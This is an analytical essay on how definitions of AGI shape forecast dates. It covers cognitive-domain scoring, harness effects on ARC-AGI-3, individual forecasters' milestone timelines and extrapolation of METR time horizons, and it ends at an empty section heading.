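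Both complaints are fair, so October 2032 has no clear relation to the date most readers care about. If software improves much faster than robots, remote work could change completely while the question stays open. If robots improve first, the question could resolve several years before AI can be trusted with a month-long project.

The harder question is still useful for comparing forecasts, because several groups have answered it. 80,000 Hours reports that 33 superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a 25% chance of AGI on this definition by about 2048. In 2023 Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters who follow AI closely, gave about 28% by 2030 on the same definition. The probabilities were similar, but the dates were about 18 years apart. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, which probably explains some of the difference. The rest comes from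 disagreement about AI, or about how much weight to give to people who chose to specialise in it.

### Ten cognitive domains

*A Definition of AGI* scores systems on ten broad domains, each worth 10% of the total, and defines AGI as a score of 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues derived the domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists developed over decades by studying which test results tend to rise and fall together.

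| Domain | Example of what a system must do | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just shown | 2 | 4 |
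| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Mentally rotate a shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech, repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The list contains no robotics. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten domains to a table of 16 broad human abilities, from which Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones. The domains are also not directly connected to jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are measuring the mind, not predicting automation.

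The definition specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so that graders can use the best tests available at the time and a company cannot simply train its model on the answers. The drawback is that two graders may give the same system different scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* says the definition is stable because nobody promoting an AI system can rewrite the psychology it is based on, but that somebody still has to choose how to adapt human tests to machines and how to weight the results.

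Few people would score 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues describe 100% as the score of a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area tested. That is more than a college degree implies, so their "well-educated adult" is close to an ideal.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the 2025 scores for its frontier model in November 2026. Newer systems would presumably score higher on vision and reasoning, but their score for long-term memory would depend on how strict the grader was. Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds that use a strength to cover for a weakness "capability contortions." An example is giving a model a huge transcript of earlier work because it cannot remember that work. They argue that these workarounds become too expensive and unreliable when a task needs weeks of accumulated context.

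### Weights and minimums

GPT-5's 57% depends on weighting the ten domains equally, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. An employer who mainly wants help with office work might give 20% each to knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning, and split the remaining 20% equally among the other six domains. GPT-5 would then score 79%. Someone who cares most about learning from experience might give 30% to long-term memory storage and split the rest equally among the other nine domains, which would give GPT-5 a score of 44%.

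The weights matter unless the pass mark is 100%, which requires every point in every domain. A system that lost half its memory points and no others would score 95% with equal weights, but 85% if memory carried 30% of the weight.

Requiring a minimum score in every domain changes the result more than changing the weights does. If a system had to get at least half the points in each domain, GPT-5 would fail in five of the ten: working memory, both kinds of long-term memory, vision and speed. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total score of 90% but no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total.

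Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaced the ordinary average with a family of stricter ones. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores in the ten domains, each average has the form

((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, so strong domains fully make up for weak ones. As p falls, the weakest domains pull the result down further. The formula becomes the geometric mean at p = 0 (multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root) and the harmonic mean at p = −1. Fourati puts GPT-5 at 58% on the ordinary average (one point above the original figure), 16% on the geometric mean and 0% on the harmonic mean. The headline measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, and gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

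The 16% depends on an arbitrary choice, so it isn't really a measurement of GPT-5. GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, which would make its geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number. A number a thousand times smaller would lower the mean from 16% to 8% without any change in GPT-5.

The strict averages are also very sensitive to small improvements. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 3 points out of 10, its ordinary average would rise from 57% to 60%, but its harmonic mean would jump from zero to 49%. Fourati supports the 24% by noting that it is close to the scores of about 18% and 10% that two versions of GPT-5 got on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable. The more basic argument, that strengths elsewhere can't compensate for a missing faculty, is much better.

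Adam Khoja, one of the paper's co-authors, estimates a 50% chance that a company will release a model that scores above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, which includes these estimates, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expect ordinary research and engineering to close most of the gaps. On a test of spatial reasoning, for example, OpenAI's models went from 43.8% in May 2024 to 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. But on a test of whether events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance.

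Long-term memory storage is the exception. Khoja and Hiscott think it needs a breakthrough, perhaps as large as the one behind the first reasoning models in 2024. With equal weights, a model with no memory storage can score at most 90%. Even a model that is perfect at everything else needs more than half the memory points to score above 95%. Khoja's forecast therefore depends largely on progress in memory. In a later note on *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, he said the latest models had made him more confident in his forecast.

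### One model and two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Memory also explains why a single model has two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, designed this test to measure how efficiently AI learns something new. The system plays simple turn-based games without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

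ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that passes information between the model and the game. The standard harness treats all companies' models alike and lets them carry forward only the notes they choose to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories into summaries.

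With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning setting was "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points more than it scored on the standard harness at maximum reasoning. The article also corrects a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, still a large improvement.

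OpenAI had objected to the standard harness in July. Its researchers noticed that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. As the history grew, the model could also no longer see its earliest moves. When the researchers retained the reasoning and summarised the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. They argued that this was the fair setup because customers use the models the same way.

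ARC Prize now publishes both results, but maintains that a future AGI should succeed with the standard harness. That harness withholds something every human player has, which is memory of their own reasoning from one move to the next. A person without it would also play badly. But summarising a long history is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues call a contortion, and although it works for a game of a few hundred moves, it might not work for a job that lasts a year.

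The choice of harness can matter even more for a weaker model. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's own harness, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. Because the company is reporting on its own product, the result needs an independent check.

The human standard also depends on the definition. People can solve all of the games, which suggests a human score of 100%, but the scoring rewards using few moves, and OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would get 48%. Astra probably beat that average on either harness, although the comparison is rough because the games may not have been the same. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. It is still well short of human level if that means solving every game under the standard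 conditions.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

In February 2026, before the release of Astra, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that current AI already has human-level general intelligence. They argued that we should judge machines as we judge each other. No person is good at everything, and we still call people intelligent when they make mistakes or know nothing about some subjects.

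Astra strengthens this case. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* describes OpenAI demonstrations in which the model designed a circuit board, filled out a tax return and built a city scene in a game design program. Its moves on ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence, because they count against the objection that language models can only repeat their training data. One model does all of this, so it is general in the plainest sense.

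Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the claim at the launch, saying "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that he also qualified it. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly said much the same a few days earlier.

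OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, and the two firms reportedly considered defining it as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject this kind of definition because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. Brockman said that no contract now depends on the word, so OpenAI risks much less by using it.

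Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also declared that AGI had arrived. Brockman shared the post and added that the AGI era might have begun with "this model, the last one, or the next one". Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, complained that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition. Marcus offered his own ten-point definition and said he thought Astra met one or two of the points.

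ARC Prize did not agree with Brockman, even though Astra had nearly completed the foundation's test, ARC-AGI-3. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called Astra the best model it had ever tested. But the foundation had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it maintained that position. The test's games have fixed rules and a definite end, and most of what people do at work has neither.

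Marcus's objection to Huang is sound, but it doesn't apply to Chen and his colleagues, who argued for a standard. By their standard of broad competence with ordinary human failings, the claim is reasonable. It is much weaker by the standard in OpenAI's charter, which requires "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI's launch materials don't formally claim AGI, and lists the results most relevant to the charter. Astra scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating workflows with several steps. A proper comparison would require human scores on the same tests, but an employee who failed at more than half of the workflows would not usually be left to work alone.

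## What individual forecasters give as their full range

Individual forecasters often give more than one date. Some date a series of milestones, from AI that can write all of a company's code to AI that outperforms every expert. Some give a median year along with the years by which they think the chance reaches 25% and 75%. When one person dates both an easy milestone and a hard one, the gap between the dates comes from the definitions, because her beliefs about AI are the same in both answers. Differences between several people's dates for the same milestone come from disagreement.

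### One forecaster and several thresholds

Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland give dates for the same series of milestones. The automated coder comes first, followed by the superhuman AI researcher, top-expert AI (which the AI Futures Project calls TED-AI) and superintelligence. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes superintelligence as AI "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks".

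Kokotajlo and colleagues updated their forecasts in April 2026. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was mid-2028, and Lifland's was mid-2030. For top-expert AI, a reader who commented on the update took a 50% date of July 2029 from its charts, presumably from Kokotajlo's. Lifland's date for top-expert AI had been January 2035 at the start of the year. The update moved the group's dates for that milestone about a year and a half earlier, which would put his at roughly mid-2033.

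Kokotajlo therefore expected about one year between the two milestones and Lifland about three. They use the same definitions and the same model, but their forecasts were two years apart for the coder. The difference grew to four years for top-expert AI because they also disagree about how quickly the first milestone leads to the second.

DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gives "minimal AGI" a 50% chance by 2028 and expects "full AGI" three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. He defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including feats such as composing symphonies and developing new scientific theories.

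In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a median of 2034 for AGI, which he defines as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 50% chance that AI smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields will follow within four years, though different systems could surpass them in different fields. He also gives a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of all knowledge-work jobs within ten years of AGI. In most of the futures he imagines, AI surpasses the geniuses before offices have finished adopting it.

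Alexander bases the ten years partly on personal computers, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer companies' did at the same stage, and AI could do much of the work of installing itself. Regulation accounts for almost all the probability he puts on a gap of more than ten years.

| Forecaster | Easier milestone | Harder milestone | Years between them |
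|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder, mid-2028 | Top-expert AI, about July 2029 | 1 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder, mid-2030 | Top-expert AI, about mid-2033 | 3 |
| Legg, about the end of 2025 | Minimal AGI, 2028 | Full AGI, 2031 to 2034 | 3 to 6 |
| Alexander, about 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, 2034 | AI smarter than top geniuses in 90% of fields | 4 |
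| Alexander, about 2026 | The same | AI actually doing half of knowledge-work jobs | 10 |
| Alexander, about 2026 | The same | AI able to produce a century of technological progress in a year | 10 |

Adding Alexander's gaps to 2034 gives about 2038 for genius-level AI and about 2044 for AI doing half of knowledge work. These sums are rough because medians don't generally add up, and with gaps as lopsided as his, the true medians could be somewhat later. He is also very unsure of the gaps. For the last milestone in the table, he gives a 25% chance of a wait under two years and a 25% chance of a wait over 50 years.

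The AI Futures Project's milestones have since moved much closer together. In November 2026, alongside their forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance of top-expert AI before 2028. Anyone who puts the chance near 65% must expect top-expert AI within months of the superhuman AI researcher. Forecasters who think AI will greatly speed up AI research tend to put the milestones close together, because each one helps to bring about the next. The choice of definition matters little to them, but far more to someone who thinks, as Alexander does, that the feedback could also die out for lack of computing power.

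### Several forecasters and nearly one threshold

In 2023, Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at the AI research group METR, each estimated the year in which AI systems would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median at around that time was 2027. Ord compares the three curves in an essay for Forethought and notes that Erdil's has since moved earlier. Erdil later gave 2045 for the full automation of remote work, so his 2023 median was probably after 2045, at least 18 years later than Kokotajlo's.

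Newer forecasts use several wordings, most of them about AI that can do all or nearly all office work.

| Forecaster | What the date is for | Date of forecast | Early dates | Median | Late dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Early 2026 | 10% by 2027, 27% by 2028 | 2030 | 76% by January 2037, 90% some time after 2050 |
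| Dwarkesh Patel | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | By early 2026 | – | 2032 | – |
| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | About 2026 | 25% by 2027 | 2034 | 75% by 2045 |
| Ord | AI able to take over the world if its goals were wrong, and doubling the rate of progress | 2026 | 10% by about 2029, 20% by about 2031 | 2038 | 90% by about 2126 |
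| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | About 2025 | – | 2045 | – |

The figure for January 2037 comes from Ord's division of Kokotajlo's curve into presidential terms. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance of top-expert AI during the current term, 35% during the next and 13% during the one after. His most likely year was 2028, but he thought the milestone was nearly three times as likely to come later.

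He and Alexander roughly agree on how likely such AI is to come very soon, but disagree about how long it will take if it doesn't. Both give about a one in four chance by 2027 or 2028, but their medians are four years apart and their dates for a 75% chance are about eight years apart. Alexander's reasons for later dates include a worldwide shortage of computing power from about 2028 and the possibility that AI will never learn from experience well enough to hold down a job. He gives some probability to dates beyond 2045 mostly in case he is fundamentally wrong about everything.

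The forecasters also treat one another's central dates as quite possible. Alexander's middle 50% runs from 2027 to 2045. That range includes every median in the table, as do the 80% intervals of Kokotajlo and Ord. The most confident person Ord quotes is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In January 2025 Amodei said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027, and a month later that something similar would almost certainly come by 2030. Kokotajlo, one of the best-known advocates of early dates, gave only an even chance by 2030.

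*How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) is the widest comparison of forecasts that use nearly the same definition. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research and forecasting tools, charted 15 forecasts: 13 from individuals, one of its own and one from Metaculus. The definition is that most purely cognitive labour "is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans". The list runs from Kokotajlo and Amodei to Erdil and his Epoch co-founder Tamay Besiroglu, and the chart's scale covers 2026 to 2046.

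FutureSearch admits that the shared definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some forecasters and says it included anyone close enough to be informative. "Most" cognitive labour is a lower bar than Kokotajlo's top-expert standard or Erdil's full automation. The chart is therefore better evidence of how each forecaster's views have changed than of the exact gap between two forecasters, since one person's forecasts remain comparable if they keep the same definition.

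Most of the forecasters moved their dates earlier from 2023 to 2025, though Besiroglu did not. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community all moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours moved his earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. FutureSearch points out that people who weigh evidence well should be as likely to be surprised in one direction as in the other, so a run of revisions in the same direction suggests that the forecasters could have moved further at the start.

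### Hassabis and ranges without a probability

FutureSearch's chart also includes Demis Hassabis, although he gives his public estimates as ranges of years. In October 2026, he estimated that it would take two to three years to reach AI that can do pretty much any cognitive task people can, perhaps including a discovery on the scale of general relativity. Tom's Guide reports that he previously estimated three to five years, and that in May he suggested about 2030 or possibly sooner.

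He didn't say how likely AGI is to arrive within those two to three years. If the range is his 80% interval, he thinks there is only about a 10% chance that AGI will come after 2029. If it covers just the years he considers most likely, he might think AGI will probably come later. Kokotajlo could also have said "about two years" in early 2026, because his most likely year was 2028, but he gave a 73% chance that AGI would arrive after 2028.

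A range like this also doesn't show how much the speaker has changed his mind. In December 2025 Hassabis gave a range of five to ten years, or roughly 2031 to 2035. He has since moved the near end about three years earlier and the far end about six. He may have become more optimistic or started describing a narrower part of the same distribution. Some of the change could be in tone, since he acknowledged this year that he had used urgent language partly to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. In April he still listed continual learning, memory and reasoning among the problems researchers had to solve before AGI.

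At about the time Hassabis was saying five to ten years, his DeepMind co-founder Legg gave 2028 for minimal AGI and a date between 2031 and 2034 for full AGI. Hassabis's demanding definition is much closer to Legg's full AGI, so the two hardly disagreed about when that milestone would arrive. Hassabis has since moved his estimate to 2028 or 2029. Either he now expects full AGI several years before Legg did, or he is talking about something closer to minimal AGI.

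### How many years the definition explains

Among forecasts of what AI will be able to do, changing the definition moves one person's date by one to ten years, with three or four more typical. The ten-year difference is Alexander's, and his later date is for AI that could produce a century of technological progress in a year, which goes well beyond most definitions of AGI. Using nearly the same definition, Patel and Alexander differ by two years, and Kokotajlo and Erdil by 15.

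Different definitions may fully explain the gap between Ord and Alexander, but not the one between Kokotajlo and Alexander. Ord's 2038 is four years after Alexander's 2034, but AI that is doubling the rate of scientific progress sounds more like Alexander's genius-level AI, which Alexander would also put at about 2038. Kokotajlo's 2030 is four years before Alexander's date, even though his top-expert standard is harder to meet than Alexander's 90% of knowledge-work jobs. On the same threshold, they would be more than four years apart.

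How much Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree depends on what Erdil means by automation. If he means that AI will be able to do all remote work in 2045, he is forecasting almost the same event as Kokotajlo, and nearly all of the 15 years between their dates comes from disagreement. If he means that AI will actually be doing the work by then, and adoption takes the ten years Alexander estimates, about ten of the 15 years come from the definition and five from disagreement. Erdil's date would then be slightly early by Alexander's standards, since Alexander expects AI to have taken over only half of knowledge work by about 2044.

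The 2023 forecasts favour the first reading. The question then was explicitly about what AI would be able to replace, and the two forecasters' answers already differed by at least 18 years. Both have since changed their forecasts, and by November 2026 Erdil was giving 2040 for full automation.

The range from 2028 to 2040 spans twelve years. If all the dates are for what AI can do, differences in definition probably account for about four of those years, and disagreement accounts for about eight. If the early dates are for ability and the late ones for widespread use, definitions could account for as many as ten. These estimates are rough because they rely on the gaps a few people expect between milestones, and the people with the earliest dates also expect the shortest gaps.

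The date of the forecast can matter as much as either. Lifland's median for top-expert AI was 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July and 2035 by November, largely because the group had corrected and then rebuilt its model. By April 2026 it was back to about mid-2033. The four-year shift in 2025, with no change of definition, was as large as the gap between his forecast and Kokotajlo's the following spring. The table above mixes forecasts from about 2025 with others from 2026, so some of the differences may reflect what each person had seen by then.

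Kokotajlo's forecasts have changed in the same way. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's August update, he had lowered his chance of top-expert AI by the end of 2027 from 25% to 23% and moved his most likely year from 2027 to 2028. Three months later, he and his colleagues gave between 35% and 65% for the same period. The forecast event differs slightly, because since August the group has assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which it had previously left unclear.

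### A small circle of forecasters

These comparisons include only a few people, who are not a random sample of AI experts. FutureSearch chose forecasters who had published at least two precise forecasts with confidence intervals, and considers them to have the best track records. But someone who thinks AGI is a century away, or that the term is meaningless, has little reason to publish a distribution and revise it every few months. The comparison therefore probably understates how much experts disagree about late dates.

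The forecasters also read one another and adjust their views. Alexander mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, siding with Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's earlier ones, partly because Kokotajlo's case depends on a long argument about computing power that Alexander can't entirely follow. Patel borrowed his curve from Todd, saying it roughly matched his own uncertainty. Kokotajlo told readers of the AI Futures Project's August update that he had assumed slower growth in AI's usefulness to programmers than the raw data implied, partly because Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, expected this. Agreement among three such forecasters is therefore weaker support for a date than agreement among three independent ones would be.

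Their published probabilities also contain a good deal of personal judgement. Brendan Halstead, another author of the same update, got a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 from the group's model. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland makes his dates later to allow for unnoticed mistakes in the model. He did the same with an earlier version and now thinks he was right to. Such adjustments are sensible, but no one else can check whether they are the right size. A forecaster who commented on the April update first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then rechecked his numbers and decided he was close to Lifland on both milestones. He added that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

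One piece of evidence can also shift the whole group's forecasts at once, as happened in November 2026. METR had sent four researchers to Anthropic for eleven weeks, and on 5 November they reported that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues call this report the biggest single reason for their new dates. According to Mowshowitz, it helped move Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz disagrees with the group only slightly, putting the chance of one arriving in 2027 at a little under 50%. He also thinks those who changed their minds should have done so months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing the same acceleration.

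Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data to protect its trade secrets, and that critics already doubted whether METR could be independent of a company whose cooperation it needs. The article also reports that the people warning about AI are closely connected. Cotra, whose forecast is in both the 2023 comparison and FutureSearch's chart, works at METR. She is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board and has made some of the most alarming recent predictions. Cotra agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

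Kokotajlo, Lifland and Alexander have all used METR's well-known measurements of how long a task AI can complete. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that these measurements have misled forecasters in the same direction. Figures from inside OpenAI and Google show that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than on tests. The length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete at an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Anthropic has not released comparable figures, so Naam cannot test the METR report directly. If he is right about OpenAI and Google, several of the earlier dates in these tables are too early for the same reason.

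## How trend models turn a threshold into a year

Naam's criticism concerns METR's time horizon, the best-known trend in AI forecasting. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, so a forecaster can pick a horizon as the threshold for AGI and extend the trend to find the year models would reach it. Repeating this for several thresholds, with everything else fixed, shows how much the choice of threshold moves the date.

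### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task, picking out the shell script from a list of four files, takes a person about three seconds, while another, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded.

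AI models then tried each task about eight times. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve of this form:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and β is 0.86 (using natural logarithms), the curve gives an 80% chance of success at 3.2 hours, which is the model's 80% horizon, and a 20% chance at 80 hours. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate.

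The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The length of a horizon, such as 16 hours, refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish several times faster.

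The 50% horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025. Over that period it doubled every 207 days. In January 2026 METR revised the task set, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The new tasks explain part of the faster doubling since 2024, because the old set gave a doubling time of 109 days for the same period. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it rated at eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

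By then METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the best models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. METR needs tasks that a model fails to find the upper limit of its ability, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

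On 20 November, METR published new results in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says some abilities are still improving exponentially but models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement.

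### From a horizon to a date

If horizons keep doubling at a constant rate, the wait for any target is

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. The starting point here is 16 hours in March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview. From there, a working month of 167 hours is 3.4 doublings away, a working year of 2,000 hours is 7.0, and three working years, or 6,000 hours, are 8.6. The table gives the results for three doubling times: one close to the pace since 2024, one a little slower, and one close to the long-run average.

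| Doubling time | One month of work (167 hours) | One year (2,000 hours) | Three years (6,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 months, January 2027 | 21 months, December 2027 | 26 months, May 2028 |
| 4 months | 14 months, May 2027 | 28 months, July 2028 | 34 months, January 2029 |
| 7 months | 24 months, March 2028 | 49 months, April 2030 | 60 months, March 2031 |

A three-year project is 36 times as long as a month-long task, but it takes less than two more years to reach if horizons double every four months, and about three more if they double every seven. Someone who thinks AGI requires month-long tasks and someone who thinks it requires three-year projects should therefore give fairly similar dates if they agree about the trend. Even when the doubling time also varies, all nine dates fall between January 2027 and March 2031. The 6,000-hour target would arrive in 2040 only if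 horizons doubled every 20 months.

Requiring a higher success rate also has a modest effect on the date if the rate rises only to 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of about three hours, and it takes 9.4 doublings to get from there to 2,000 hours. At four months per doubling, that is 38 months, so the threshold is reached in May 2029, ten months later than the date for 50%.

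Errors in the starting value matter less than the width of METR's intervals suggests. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the four-month pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. However, it could change more if METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

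The 2025 paper made the same kind of projection for month-long tasks and got a central date of mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The table's dates for that target are one to two and a half years earlier, mostly because horizons have since grown faster than the long-run trend. The paper's interval accounted for errors in the data but not for future changes in the trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to 2,000 hours, and its error bands similarly account for which models METR tested but not for which tasks it chose.

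The formula also treats every doubling as equally hard. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the step from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than the step from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are a factor of ten. Nobody has good measurements of the steps from a day to a year, so those steps could take more or less time than the table assumes.

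### Work that the tasks leave out

If the exponential trend continues, differences in the required task length can't alone explain why forecasts range from 2028 to 2040. The rest of that range must come from kinds of work that METR doesn't sample, a demand for higher reliability, or a change in the trend.

According to a January 2026 note for METR by one of the paper's main authors, horizons for visual computer tasks, such as clicking through ordinary software, are 40 to 100 times shorter than for programming, partly because models see poorly. A hundredfold gap is 6.6 doublings. METR found similar exponential trends across several domains, and if visual computer tasks improve at the same pace as programming, they would lag it by 27 months at a four-month doubling time and by almost four years at seven months. The note's only physical example is making coffee in the real world, where it puts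 Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about two minutes, roughly 60 times shorter than on METR's own tasks.

A task's measured length also depends on how well the person being timed knows the job. Kwa and colleagues tested AI on real changes to METR's own software and timed both outside contractors and the staff who maintained the code on the same work. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, and the AI performed as their times would predict. A task that METR measures at 16 hours might therefore take an experienced employee one to three hours. Replacing that employee would take two to four more doublings than replacing a new contractor.

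Other differences are harder to convert into doublings. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are too unlike real work for us to learn much from the trend. A computer can score all of them, none involves working with or against other agents, and few penalize a single mistake. Kwa and colleagues had looked for this problem by rating the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them just as quickly as on the others. This is some reassurance about the rate of progress, but even the messiest tasks had automatic scoring.

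In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good tests is part of AI research, and forecasters can't extrapolate a time horizon from a success rate of zero.

It is also unclear what a time horizon means for very long tasks. Most projects that last months involve working with other people, but none of METR's original tasks do. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to do a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager, or without any help at all. The METR note concludes that there is no right answer, so the 6,000-hour column could describe either system.

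### The cost of reliability

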